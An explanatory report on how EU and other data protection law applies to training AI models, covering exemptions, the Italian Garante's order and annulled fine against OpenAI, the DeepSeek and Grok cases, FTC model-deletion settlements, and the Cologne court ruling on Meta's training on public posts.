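# Data protection exemptions for AI training and the oversight they remove

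## What data protection law asks of an AI developer, and how exemptions work

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about people. Many countries have modelled their rules on the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). It applies to companies and public bodies, including firms outside Europe that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It covers personal data, meaning information relating to a person who is identified or can be identified. "Processing" is the legal term for nearly anything done with such data, from collecting and storing to copying and deleting.

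These rules apply to AI developers because they train their models on text that contains personal information. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns by adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers, until it predicts text well. The text includes forum posts, news stories, reviews and family blogs, which contain a lot of information about people. Developers often tell regulators that the GDPR is hard to apply to training, and several governments have loosened developers' duties or are about to. People tend to call any such rule an exemption, whether it frees AI training from one duty or from all of them.

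### One dataset, from collection to release

Suppose a French company that runs a gardening forum wants to build a chatbot. It plans to train the chatbot on ten years of members' posts and several million pages scraped, or copied by a program, from the open web. Because the company decides why and how to use the data, it is the controller, the party with nearly all the duties. A contractor who runs the scraper on the company's instructions is a processor and has fewer obligations.

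The company must define a purpose before it collects any data. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, does not accept "the development and improvement of an AI system" as a purpose. *AI system development* (2026), its step-by-step guide for developers, asks them to state the type of system and the functions and capabilities that are technically feasible. The guide also recommends naming the foreseeable capabilities that carry the most risk, but only as good practice.

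The company next needs a legal basis, the ground that makes the processing lawful. The GDPR offers six, including consent, contract and legitimate interest. The company could ask its members for consent, but it has no means of contacting most of the people who wrote the several million web pages it scraped. For the scraped data it will probably rely on legitimate interest, which does not require consent but does require the company to weigh its own interest against those of the people concerned.

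Sensitive data, such as information on health, religion or sexual orientation, need more than a legal basis, because Article 9 prohibits their use unless one of ten exceptions applies. A member who mentions that arthritis has ended her digging has put health data into the dataset. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when a company gathers data in bulk and cannot separate the items at the time, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition, unless an exception applies. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of Europe's national regulators, cited that ruling in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), its main statement on AI models. Read literally, the ruling would cover almost any large scrape of the web. As a practical response, the CNIL's checklist for developers, *Development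 of AI Systems* (2026), calls for filtering out sensitive data and immediately deleting any that gets through.

Reusing the members' posts raises a problem under purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Members wrote to get advice about slugs, and nobody told them about a chatbot. Unless they consent, the company has to assess whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one, considering the link between the two, the context in which members posted, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for members, and safeguards such as replacing names with codes.

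Data minimisation limits what goes into the dataset, but the CNIL accepts very large training sets. It expects the developer to decide in advance which categories of data are relevant, filter out the rest, and avoid sites that disallow scraping, for instance through a robots.txt file, which lists what automated visitors should not fetch.

The company must also tell its members before it reuses their posts. It has at most a month to tell people whose data it scraped, but it may post a public notice instead if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft out for consultation, acknowledge that scraping often happens without people's awareness. A notice on the website of a company they have never heard of will do little to change that. The CNIL also recommends a reasonable delay between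 the notice and the training, because people can do far less about their data once the model exists.

The impact assessment is the duty closest to a safety review. It is a written analysis of the risks to people, which the controller must complete before any high-risk processing. The controller describes the project, judges whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and lists the risks and the measures against them. The CNIL strongly recommends an assessment when a project meets two of five criteria, and the gardening company meets at least three: large scale, combined datasets and new technology. The risks on the CNIL's list include leaks of training data, discrimination, invented statements about real people, and "systemic and serious ethical risks" from deployment. But the developer of a general-purpose model can assess only the development phase, because it does not know what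 its customers will do.

If the assessment shows a high risk that the company could not reduce, the company must consult the data protection authority before it starts. The authority has eight weeks to respond, or fourteen in complex cases, and may use any of its powers, including a ban. In the ordinary procedure, this is the main point at which a regulator sees a project before training, and it happens only if the company itself finds that the risk is still high. The company also keeps a record of its purposes, the categories of data and people, the recipients and the planned deletion dates, and shows it to the authority on request.

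Individual rights are harder to exercise once data has been used to train a model. People can ask for access to their data, for correction and for erasure, and where the company relies on legitimate interest, they can object on grounds of their own situation. The company can fairly easily find and delete a person's posts in the dataset. But models memorise some of their training passages, and users can sometimes extract them. The EDPB therefore holds that a model may itself contain personal data, which regulators must judge case by case. If it does, the rights extend to the model. The CNIL's default remedy is then to retrain the model, provided the developer still has the training data, and the developer may handle requests in batches. Where retraining would be disproportionate, the developer can filter the model's output instead.

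Correction is even harder once a company offers its model for download. The company must notify each recipient of any erasure unless that proves impossible, and the CNIL suggests contracts that oblige users to move to the latest version. Recipients who ignore the notice or the contract still have the old copy.

The data protection authority can intervene at any stage. It can demand information, carry out audits, enter premises, access all the personal data involved, and limit or ban the processing. The maximum EU fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the basic principles or of people's rights, and half that for failures over records or impact assessments. The authority can also order deletion. According to the EDPB, this may cover part of a dataset or, where that is not possible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the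 model itself.

Several Asian laws rely more on consent. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no general legitimate-interest ground, so an organisation needs consent unless its use appears on a short statutory list. Japan requires consent before a company collects sensitive data, passes personal data to third parties or goes beyond the purpose it stated. South Korea recognises legitimate interest only where it clearly outweighs the person's rights. Developers cannot feasibly get consent from millions of strangers, which helps explain why these countries have looked for special rules for AI. The United States has no general federal data protection statute. Separate laws cover health providers, children's data and other sectors, a growing number of states have consumer privacy acts, and the Federal Trade Commission pursues unfair or deceptive practices. An American developer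 who scrapes the open web may need no exemption, because few data protection duties apply.

### The routes out

Developers and legislators have found five ways around these duties: anonymous data, research or statistics, legitimate interest, public data, and clauses written specifically for AI.

Anonymity is the most complete way out of data protection law, which does not apply to information from which nobody can reasonably identify a person. The developer then has no duties under that law over the data, and the regulator has no powers over it. The law still covers the anonymising itself, because that starts with personal data. Replacing names with codes is generally not enough, because the resulting pseudonymised data remains personal data at least for whoever holds the key. *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026), from Iceland's Data Protection Authority, summarises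 the test in new draft guidelines as whether anyone can single out a record, link it to other data, or infer something about an individual. A trained model can also qualify as anonymous, in which case the duties cover its training but not its later use.

Research and statistics are partly exempt from data protection law. Reusing data for these purposes counts as compatible with the purpose for which it was collected, so no separate compatibility test is needed, and controllers may keep the data longer. They may omit individual notices that would be impossible, disproportionate or seriously harmful to the project, and refuse erasure where it would seriously impair the work. National law may also restrict the rights of access, correction and objection, or permit the use of sensitive data. The requirements for a legal basis, minimisation, security and an impact assessment still apply, and the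 regulator keeps its full powers. Controllers must also add safeguards, such as pseudonymisation where the work allows it. The exemption's reach depends heavily on who counts as a researcher. Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026) reports that the EDPB's draft guidelines cover commercial as well as academic research, including research that relies on AI.

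Legitimate interest is one way of meeting the duty to have a legal basis, whereas an exemption removes a duty altogether. A developer that relies on it is still bound by the duties of notice, minimisation and impact assessment, the separate rule on sensitive data, and the regulator's powers. It must also weigh its interests against those of the people whose data it uses, and respect their right to object. It avoids only the need to ask for consent, though in practice that can be the duty that matters most. For web scraping, consent is effectively out of the question anyway, according to *Caught in the web*, the law firm Slaughter and May's reading of the EDPB draft. The company also does the weighing itself and has a stake in the result. If a legislator or regulator declares in advance that AI training qualifies as a legitimate interest, it partly settles the matter before anyone has looked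 at a particular dataset, so it makes sense to study such declarations alongside true exemptions.

The GDPR does not exempt personal data merely because it is public. It lifts its ban on processing sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public", which according to the Court of Justice takes a clear affirmative act by that person, but the developer still needs a legal basis and must meet all the other duties. India's data protection act, by contrast, does not apply to personal data that people have themselves made public, so its notice requirements, individual rights and supervision do not cover that data.

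Finally, some legislators write AI into the statute by name, though these clauses differ widely in what they remove. Japan has chosen to count AI training as the making of statistics, while South Korea requires the regulator's approval before training. In the EU, the member states' governments agreed on 21 October 2026 to a negotiating position that includes a new Article 88 bis. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, the article would allow developers to use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, which many already rely on but which has been legally contested. It is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments would leave the definition of personal data unchanged, so they would not widen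 the anonymity route in that way.

### Four questions to put to any exemption

Two exemptions can remove the same legal duties but leave very different amounts of oversight. The difference depends on who decides that the exemption applies, whether they decide before or after training, what the developer has to publish, and what anyone can still undo.

Under the ordinary rules, a developer first decides for itself whether its processing is lawful. It must be able to prove that it was right, and the regulator can overrule it. The same is true when a company applies an exemption to itself, but the exemption often removes the paperwork a regulator would use to notice a mistake. The EDPB says that claiming a model is anonymous is not enough to take it outside the GDPR, but a regulator that does not know the model exists will not ask for evidence. When an exemption requires approval from a regulator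 or an ethics committee, an outsider must see the project before it can start.

The timing of a check matters because training is expensive and hard to reverse. A check beforehand delays the project, but by the time of a later check the product is finished and has users and revenue, which will put pressure on a regulator weighing proportionality. The GDPR also requires less publication than people tend to suppose. Controllers must give people a notice, but they need not publish their impact assessment or their weighing of interests. The EDPB does tell regulators to consider whether a company that deploys a model has published its weighing of interests. A separate EU statute, the AI Act, requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and a data protection exemption does not remove that duty.

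A regulator can order deletion only where it finds a breach, so a wide exemption removes this remedy along with the duty. Even under the ordinary rules, a company may be able to keep running a model it trained unlawfully. In the EDPB's view, if the company then makes the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, and the earlier breach should not affect that operation. The regulator can still punish the company for the training.

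## ChatGPT in Italy: what a regulator could stop under the ordinary rules

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". No exemption covered it, although the company later disputed the date from which the GDPR applied. Four months after the launch, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop using data about people in Italy, and the company closed the service there. The Garante got most of the changes it wanted within a month. It fined OpenAI nineteen months after the order, but a court has since annulled the fine.

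### The order of 30 March 2023

The case began with a software bug that let some users see the titles of other people's conversations for about nine hours on 20 March 2023. The bug may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers, 440 of them in Italy. The Garante learned of it from the press and opened an inquiry on its own initiative. On 30 March its president signed an urgent order that provisionally limited OpenAI's processing of data about people in Italy. OpenAI had 20 days to reply and blocked access for Italian users, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law.

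The authority based its order on four grounds, and the bug was not one of them. Its later fining decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), restates the grounds. OpenAI had not given adequate notice to its users or to others whose data it had collected. It had no legal basis for training its models on personal data. ChatGPT made false statements about people, contrary to the GDPR's accuracy principle. OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13. A rule declaring AI training lawful would have removed only the legal-basis ground. The duty of notice would still have applied, and the other two grounds concerned the running service.

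On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, seven of them by the end of the month. In its press release, Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), it explained that compliance would remove the urgency on which the order rested. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven, and it reopened ChatGPT in Italy the same day. The conditions and OpenAI's responses, as Garante Privacy later recorded them, were these:

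| Condition and deadline | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Explain the training to users and non-users, and show users the notice before they sign up (30 April) | Published a policy on training and linked to it from the home, log-in and registration pages |
| Let users and non-users object to training (30 April) | Offered Europeans an online form, and users an opt-out for their chats |
| Correct false statements about people, or erase the data if correction is impossible (30 April) | Took requests by email or form, and went on researching correction |
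| Stop relying on contract as the basis for training on users' data, and choose consent or legitimate interest (30 April) | Chose legitimate interest |
| Add an age gate (30 April) | Asked new users for a date of birth, refused under-13s, and asked teenagers to confirm a parent's consent |
| Run an information campaign in the main Italian media, with content agreed in advance (15 May) | Gave a newspaper interview and bought space in two papers, without agreeing the content |
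| Submit a plan for real age verification (31 May, to work by 30 September) | Hired a specialist firm, Yoti, to check ages by selfie, identity document or bank card |

None of the conditions required OpenAI to delete a dataset or to retrain or withdraw a model, and none concerned the model's capabilities. OpenAI told the Garante that it handles an erasure request by stopping ChatGPT from returning the information and by filtering it out of the training data for future models. The main gain for training practice was that non-users could now object. OpenAI confirmed that they had no way to do so before the Garante stepped in, whereas users had been able to opt out through customer support since the launch and through an online form since February 2023.

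The Garante also learned, through two rounds of questions, how OpenAI had trained its models. More than 99% of the pre-training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and OpenAI had licensed or produced the rest. The company filtered out hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that mainly aggregate personal information. It said it could not exclude personal information in advance because the model needs that information to learn how language works.

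OpenAI should have had its impact assessment and its weighing of interests ready before the launch. The company and its lawyers started on the impact assessment on 11 January 2023, six weeks after the launch, and finished a first draft on 24 February. The weighing of interests is undated, and the company handed it over only when the Garante asked for it. Until the bug made the news, nobody outside the company had much reason to ask for either document.

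### The fine, and why a court annulled it

The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024. OpenAI argued that the GDPR had begun to apply only once people in the EU discovered ChatGPT and used it as a service, and that the company had described its work openly in some 170 posts and papers since 2016. It also said that it had fewer than 400 employees at the start of 2023 and was receiving questions from many authorities at once. The Garante answered that the law applied from the launch, because a company that puts a free, easy service online for the whole world is offering it to Europeans, regardless of who then discovers it. It also thought that ordinary people, especially those who had never used ChatGPT, were unlikely to search through research papers to find out what had happened to their data.

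The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58% of its 2023 turnover, in a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced on 20 December. It was the first GDPR fine for generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). Of this, €9 million was for the missing legal basis, the poor notices and the lack of age checks. Another €320,000 was for reporting the March bug to the Irish authority instead of the Garante. The remaining €5.68 million, more than a third of the total, was for the information campaign, which OpenAI had run without the Garante's agreement and on too small a scale to reach the public. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign.

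The Italian regulator fined OpenAI for failing to show that it had chosen any legal basis before the launch. It did not rule on the broader question of whether legitimate interest can justify training on scraped data, which matters most to developers, and left that to the Irish authority. It also referred the accuracy complaint to Ireland because it considered ChatGPT's errors to be ongoing.

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, a company established in the EU has a single lead authority, the regulator in the country of its main EU establishment. Ireland's regulator took on that role for OpenAI on 15 February 2024, when the company's Irish subsidiary became its main EU establishment, three weeks after the Garante had opened proceedings. The Garante reasoned that Ireland took over any breach still in progress, while Italy kept those that were complete.

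The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's court of first instance, disagreed and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The judge relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion that if a company sets up in the EU during an investigation, the pending proceedings pass to the new lead authority. Competence is fixed only when an authority takes its final decision, and in February 2024 the Garante's final decision was still nine months away. She found no legal basis for treating completed breaches differently. She added that if a court had to separate finished breaches from continuing ones, it would have to examine the merits before settling which authority was competent. Other national authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland. She did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law, because she had decided the case on competence.

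OpenAI never had to pay the fine. The same court had suspended it a year earlier in return for a guarantee covering the full amount, and the judgment cancelled that guarantee.

The court's full reasons became available on 28 May (PPC Land, 2026). A week later, two legal scholars criticised them on the European Law Blog. In *Establish, Then Escape?*, Christakis and Monga (2026) argue that the court explained why Italy lost competence but not how Ireland could acquire it over conduct that ended before OpenAI had any Irish establishment. If they are right, a company can launch from abroad, break the rules, then open an EU office and leave no authority able to punish it for the earlier breach. Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that about a dozen European authorities are investigating in parallel. If its operators gained recognition for an EU establishment a month before one of those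 authorities issued a fine, the court's reasoning would invalidate that fine and every other one pending. Christakis and Monga think the question may need to go to the EU's Court of Justice.

The judgment does not affect the 2023 order, because OpenAI had challenged only the fine and the new campaign. The judge noted that any authority concerned may take provisional measures in urgent cases, even where another authority leads. The GDPR limits them to three months. A national regulator can therefore still stop a service quickly, though it may no longer be able to punish the company for its earlier conduct.

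### Grok, DeepSeek and the American deletion orders

In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead authority for the social network X, asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of the AI company xAI. No lead authority had used such powers over AI before, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). In June 2024 the Commission had persuaded Meta to pause a similar plan without a lawsuit.

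Before any ruling, X undertook to stop using posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. It made the undertaking permanent in September, which ended the case about a month after it began. Grok stayed on the market. The undertaking removed only those posts from training and did not settle whether X could use later ones. In April 2025 the Commission opened a formal inquiry into X's use of public posts to train Grok.

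The Garante also used the power it had used on OpenAI to ban DeepSeek, a chatbot run by two Chinese companies that had gathered millions of downloads within days (Garante Privacy, 2026). It issued the ban on 30 January 2025, two days after first asking the companies what data they collected. They had replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. Unlike OpenAI, they did not negotiate, and Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban as still in force in March 2026. The ban keeps the service off the Italian market but does not affect the models, which DeepSeek publishes for anyone to download and which other people can run in Italy without the company.

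The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required companies to destroy models, which neither the Italian nor the Irish authority did in these cases. Its first such order to an AI developer was against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The company had used customers' photos to develop face recognition, and had kept photos from closed accounts despite promising to delete them. Under a settlement that the FTC proposed in January 2021 and finalized that May, Everalbum had to delete those photos and any models and algorithms it had developed from users' pictures. It had already shut down the app in the summer of 2020.

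In March 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo agreed to pay $1.5 million over a weight-loss app that had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' permission. They also had to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled with the FTC over a face recognition system that had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and the algorithms built on them. Rite Aid had stopped using the system in 2020.

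All three companies settled, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC may force a company to destroy a model. The models were also fairly narrow products. A company ordered to delete a general-purpose language model because of some of its training text would lose far more and have far more reason to fight the order.

### Objections to the way regulators used the power

Critics attacked the Garante's order within days. In *ChatGPT interdit en Italie*, Wery (2023) found it rushed and poorly reasoned, and thought it missed the fundamental questions that AI raises under the GDPR. In a mailing-list message that Benedetto (2023) quoted in reply, the lawyer Carlo Blengino complained that the president had signed the order alone without explaining why it could not wait for the full board.

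The timing of Garante Privacy's intervention looks accidental. ChatGPT had been running for four months, and its training data was older still. The new development in March 2023 was a bug that made the news. The regulator later found that the breaches had ended only because it intervened, which is a good reason for acting but does not explain why it acted then.

It is harder to judge whether the authority understood the technology well enough. It asked detailed questions about filtering, pre-training and fine-tuning, but depended on OpenAI's letters and a hearing for the answers. The age gate it accepted in April 2023 relied on whatever date of birth a user typed. False statements about people were probably the hardest of the four problems technically. The authority accepted partial measures on them in 2023 and passed the file to Ireland in 2024. By then an EDPB task force had concluded that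 OpenAI should warn users how unreliable the answers can be, and that a warning does not release it from the accuracy principle. One advantage of the authority's modest demands was that OpenAI could meet most of them in four weeks. An order to retrain would probably have meant a far longer closure.

Penalties are the weakest part of the enforcement record. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023, but Cross-Border Data Forum found that none had published a final decision on the launch period by March 2026. Days before the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon. The court largely accepted that Amazon had committed the breaches, but held that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. The OpenAI fine had also raised doubts about proportionality because it was close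 to the €20 million imposed on Clearview AI, a company notorious for mass face recognition.

The same commentary also defends the regulators by crediting the Garante's order with the privacy notice, the opt-out and the age checks, and argues that OpenAI would not have made such changes voluntarily. This gives the order slightly too much credit, because OpenAI had started its impact assessment in January 2023 and had revised its privacy policy two weeks before the order. But the revised policy contained nothing for non-users, and OpenAI committed to age verification only after the Garante required it.

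The Garante has continued to fine AI companies since the ruling. In July 2026 it fined Character Technologies, the American operator of the chatbot service Character.AI, €158,000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. The Garante found that the company's privacy notices and protection for minors were weak and that, like OpenAI, it had written its impact assessment late.

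## Meta's use of public posts: training on legitimate interest

The Italian regulator never ruled on whether a company may train a model on personal data because it has a legitimate interest in doing so. The question came up again in June 2024, when Meta announced a plan to train its AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts without asking for consent. Regulators delayed the plan for eleven months, a German court then refused to stop it, and Meta started training on 27 May 2025.

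### The announcement and the pause

Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead authority, about its plan to train AI on public posts in March 2024. Users learned of it in June from an email about a new privacy policy that would take effect on the 26th. The company wanted European posts so that Llama, its family of language models, would better reflect the "languages, geography and cultural references" of its users there, according to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*.

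Anyone who did not want to take part had to fill in a form, a process Meta had made deliberately cumbersome, according to the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Legal complaint against Metas use of personal content for AI training* (2024). On 6 June noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian activist Max Schrems, said it had complained to 11 national authorities and asked them to use their urgent powers, as Italy had done against OpenAI. The Austrian authority refused the request on 9 August and passed the complaint to Ireland three weeks later, according to noyb's case log, *C081-06 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*.

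The Irish Commission asked Meta to wait, and Meta agreed but said it was disappointed. In September the Commission asked the EDPB for an opinion, because Europe's national regulators had no common position on training models with personal data.

On 2 July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, formally ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' data for AI training and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais a day. Brazilian law does not accept legitimate interest as a basis for using sensitive data, which public posts were bound to contain. The ANPD also thought Meta had explained the change poorly, made it hard to object and was not protecting children's data. Meta switched off its generative AI features in Brazil later that month.

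The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps and to simplify the objection form. Meta also promised to exclude the accounts of under-18s until the authority reached a final decision. Meta kept legitimate interest as its legal basis. The Brazilian order delayed the training by about two months and led to better notice and an easier way to object, much as the Italian order had done with ChatGPT.

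### The test, and Meta's second attempt

The EDPB adopted its opinion on 17 December 2024. To use legitimate interest as a legal basis, a company must meet three conditions. Its interest must be lawful, precisely stated and real rather than speculative. The use of personal data must be necessary, meaning that it serves the purpose and no less intrusive method would serve it just as well. And the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest (the balancing test). The EDPB cited developing a chatbot to assist users as an example of an interest that may qualify. It also set out when a model counts as anonymous, which also matters for the Australian chest X-rays.

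In April 2025 Meta announced that it would go ahead with the training, saying that regulators had "affirmed" that its original approach met its legal obligations, according to Fortune (2025). This was an overstatement, because the EDPB had answered general questions and left individual cases to the national authorities. The EDPB has kept to that position, and used it in its February 2026 statement, *Digital Omnibus*, to argue that the GDPR needs no special clause on legitimate interest for AI.

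Meta's revised plan covered adults' public posts and comments and their questions to its chatbot, Meta AI, but not private messages. The company had added technical measures to remove identifying details and had promised to honour every objection form. The Irish Commission collected comments from the other European authorities, recommended further changes, and did not ban the training. It told Meta to report in October 2025 on whether the safeguards worked. A regulator had therefore reviewed the project before training began, which had not happened with ChatGPT, but it never issued a reasoned decision that anyone could examine or appeal.

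Two groups tried to stop the training. noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter on 14 May. Meta answered that it was "fully compliant with EU data protection rules", according to Brussels Signal's *Meta takes on European digital rights watchdog over user data* (2025). The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state, applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction on 12 May. The court heard the case on 22 May and refused the injunction the next day.

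The judgment, which the association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, contains the fullest judicial analysis of the test in this dispute. Because the proceedings were urgent, the judges made only a summary review, and Meta only had to show that its version of the facts was more likely than not. The association had limited its application to posts, so the court did not rule on training with chatbot conversations.

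### Interest and necessity

The court readily accepted Meta's interest as legitimate. The company wanted to offer an assistant, adapted to regional habits, that answers questions in chats, helps plan a holiday and drafts text. A commercial interest is enough, and Meta's was not speculative because the company was about to start. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who supervises Meta locally and had doubts about the plan, agreed on this point.

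Necessity was more contested. The association argued that Meta could instead use anonymised or synthetic data, or train only on people's conversations with the chatbot, and that Meta had to show that each item of data was necessary. The judges replied that the EDPB had accepted legitimate interest as a possible basis for training, and that courts should not undo this by setting conditions nobody could meet. They saw no reliable alternative, at least within the limits of an urgent case. Scraping the web would have intruded further on people's rights, because Meta's safeguards would not have applied.

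This approach makes necessity depend heavily on how a company describes its goal. Meta wanted an assistant that knew regional habits, so posts from the region were necessary to build it. Other developers could likewise describe their products to fit whatever data they hold. The court also relied on Meta's account of what the model needed. Pesch (below) doubts that anyone, including Meta, knows yet whether social media posts will improve Llama much.

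Schrems challenged the same step on different grounds. According to Arab News' *Meta faces row over plan to use European data for AI*, he called it "totally absurd" that Meta should need everyone's data from the past 20 years. He said Meta could ask for consent, and that it would be plenty if a tenth of its roughly 400 million European users agreed. Meta had its users' email addresses and wrote to them about the training, so it did not face the usual obstacle to consent, which is reaching people. Consent would not have solved everything, though, because a user cannot agree on behalf of the friends she writes about.

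### Weighing the interests

For the balancing test the court looked mainly at what training does to the people concerned and whether they could have expected it.

In assessing the effects of training, the court noted that anyone could already read the posts and search engines could find them. It did not expect training to expose people to new social or professional harm as a rule. It accepted that a model can memorise and reproduce personal data, that people cannot see how such a model works, and that developers can delete data from a trained model only to a limited extent. It weighed these risks against Meta's de-identification measures. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the measures covered full names, email and postal addresses, phone numbers, bank and card details, number plates and similar identifiers, but faces in photos stayed visible. The court did not treat the result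 as anonymous, but it had no doubt that the measures reduced the overall risk.

The court held that users could reasonably expect the training only for content they posted from 26 June 2024, the start date in Meta's first announcement. Meta had pointed out that other AI companies were already scraping the web, but the court answered that a possibly abusive industry practice does not shape what people may legitimately expect. The Hamburg commissioner would have set the date later, at 27 May 2025. He distinguished between using data to improve an existing service, which users might foresee, and using it to build a separate model open to everyone.

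That left nearly everything people had posted since they joined. The court allowed Meta to use it all the same, on different grounds for different groups:

| Whose data | Why the court allowed it | Who can keep it out |
|---|---|---|
| Users' own posts from 26 June 2024 | They should have expected it | The user, by objecting or making the posts private |
| Users' own older posts | They could prevent it by objecting | The user, in the same two ways |
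| People who appear in someone else's posts | The intrusion was fairly slight, given the safeguards | Only the account holder |
| People who appear on the pages of schools, clubs or companies | The same | Only the institution, by making the content private, because the objection form does not cover such pages |

The reasoning is weakest for the last two groups. A person who has never used Facebook may appear in a cousin's holiday photos without expecting the training or being able to object to it. The court acknowledged this but relied on the de-identification measures and the small chance that a model trained on so much data would retain a single mention. That is reasonable for one passing mention but less reassuring for people whose names or faces recur across many posts, because repetition makes memorisation more likely.

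Children are in a similar position. Meta excluded accounts registered to minors, but parents, schools and kindergartens post pictures of children. The court accepted that these would end up in the training set and said it had taken this into account. Some minors also have adult accounts because they gave a false age, which Meta does not reliably prevent. In the 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could justify Meta's large-scale use of personal data, particularly when the user is a child. The Norwegian Consumer Council (2025) cited the same judgment in a letter to Meta. The Court of Justice had rejected legitimate interest as a basis for personalised advertising because users could not reasonably expect it, and the council thought Meta's case for AI training was no better.

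The German judges gave Meta's interest extra weight because EU legislators had said in the preamble to the AI Act that they wanted Europe to lead in trustworthy AI. The judges thus used public policy to strengthen a private company's commercial interest, although no statute yet recognised AI training as a legitimate interest.

The court counted only the effects of the training itself. It held that harms from later use of the model, such as disinformation or manipulation, were not yet foreseeable enough and that people could sue over them separately. The EDPB tells regulators to look further ahead and consider, for instance, whether a developer has taken steps against deepfakes and phishing. The court also treated any failure by Meta to carry out an impact assessment as irrelevant, because a breach of that duty does not make the processing itself unlawful. A regulator can still fine a company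 that skips the assessment, but on this view a consumer group cannot use the omission to stop the training.

### Sensitive data

The GDPR's ban on using sensitive data (Article 9) was the hardest obstacle. The court had no doubt that the training set would contain such data, which in principle brought the whole set under the ban. An exception applied where users had posted about their own health or religion on a public account, because they had made the information public themselves. It did not cover what users wrote about other people, because nobody can waive the protection for someone else.

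The Cologne court got around the ban on processing sensitive data by relying on a 2019 ruling, in which the Court of Justice held that the ban applies to search engines but takes effect only when the person concerned asks for a link to be removed. The Cologne court reasoned that the same should hold for a developer that does not seek out sensitive data, so a request has to "activate" the ban. It argued that Article 9, read literally, would make it impossible to train generative AI on mass data in Europe, and that the legislators who wrote the AI Act cannot have wanted that.

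The court noticed an obvious flaw in the analogy. A search engine can remove a link at any time, whereas a developer can delete data from a trained model only with difficulty. The judges were unsure enough to say they would consider referring the question to the Court of Justice if the case went to a full trial. heise online quoted the lawyer Valentino Halim, who welcomed a "business-friendly decision" but found parts of the reasoning surprising. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the decision "unbelievable".

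### How the court reached its decision, and what followed

The law firm Freshfields (2025) thought the court had dismissed the application "convincingly". In *AI hot mess* (2025), Paulina Jo Pesch, a law professor in Erlangen, disagreed on nearly every point. She spoke to two people who had attended the six-hour hearing, one of them from the association's side, and obtained the three-page minutes, which record almost none of the argument.

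By their account, the judges said at the hearing that the plan would clearly break another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, which forbids the largest platforms to combine personal data from separate services. They suggested that Meta delay the training by two or three months or start with only one of its networks, but Meta refused. The next day the court held that putting partly de-identified posts from both networks into one training set does not combine data in the sense the Act forbids, because nobody links the records of the same person.

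Pesch also criticises the evidence. The court relied on statements by a Meta manager, which the judgment treats as sworn although they lacked the required form, and on a one-page press release that the Irish Commission issued the night before the hearing. The press release cited no provision of the GDPR. The judgment does not mention Llama, and Pesch thinks the judges may not have realised that Meta was training a general-purpose model that other companies could build into their own products. She concedes that a change of mind after a hearing is not improper in itself. Her stronger point is that the judges could not weigh the risks properly without knowing what the model was for.

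The ruling also ended the only regulatory attempt to stop the training in Germany. Hamburg's commissioner had wanted to block the use of German users' data for at least three months, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). He dropped the plan on 27 May, the day the training began, to keep the European position consistent.

A Dutch foundation, SOMI, then applied to the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein, a month after the training had started. On 12 August 2025 the court dismissed the application without examining the merits. It held that the matter was not urgent, because SOMI had known about the plan since 14 April and had waited too long. Pesch objects that SOMI was challenging training already under way, not the plan. She adds that Meta made clear only at the Cologne hearing that it would use the posts for Llama. If other courts follow the Schleswig ruling, opponents will have to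 seek an urgent order in the few weeks between the announcement and the start of training, when they know least about the project.

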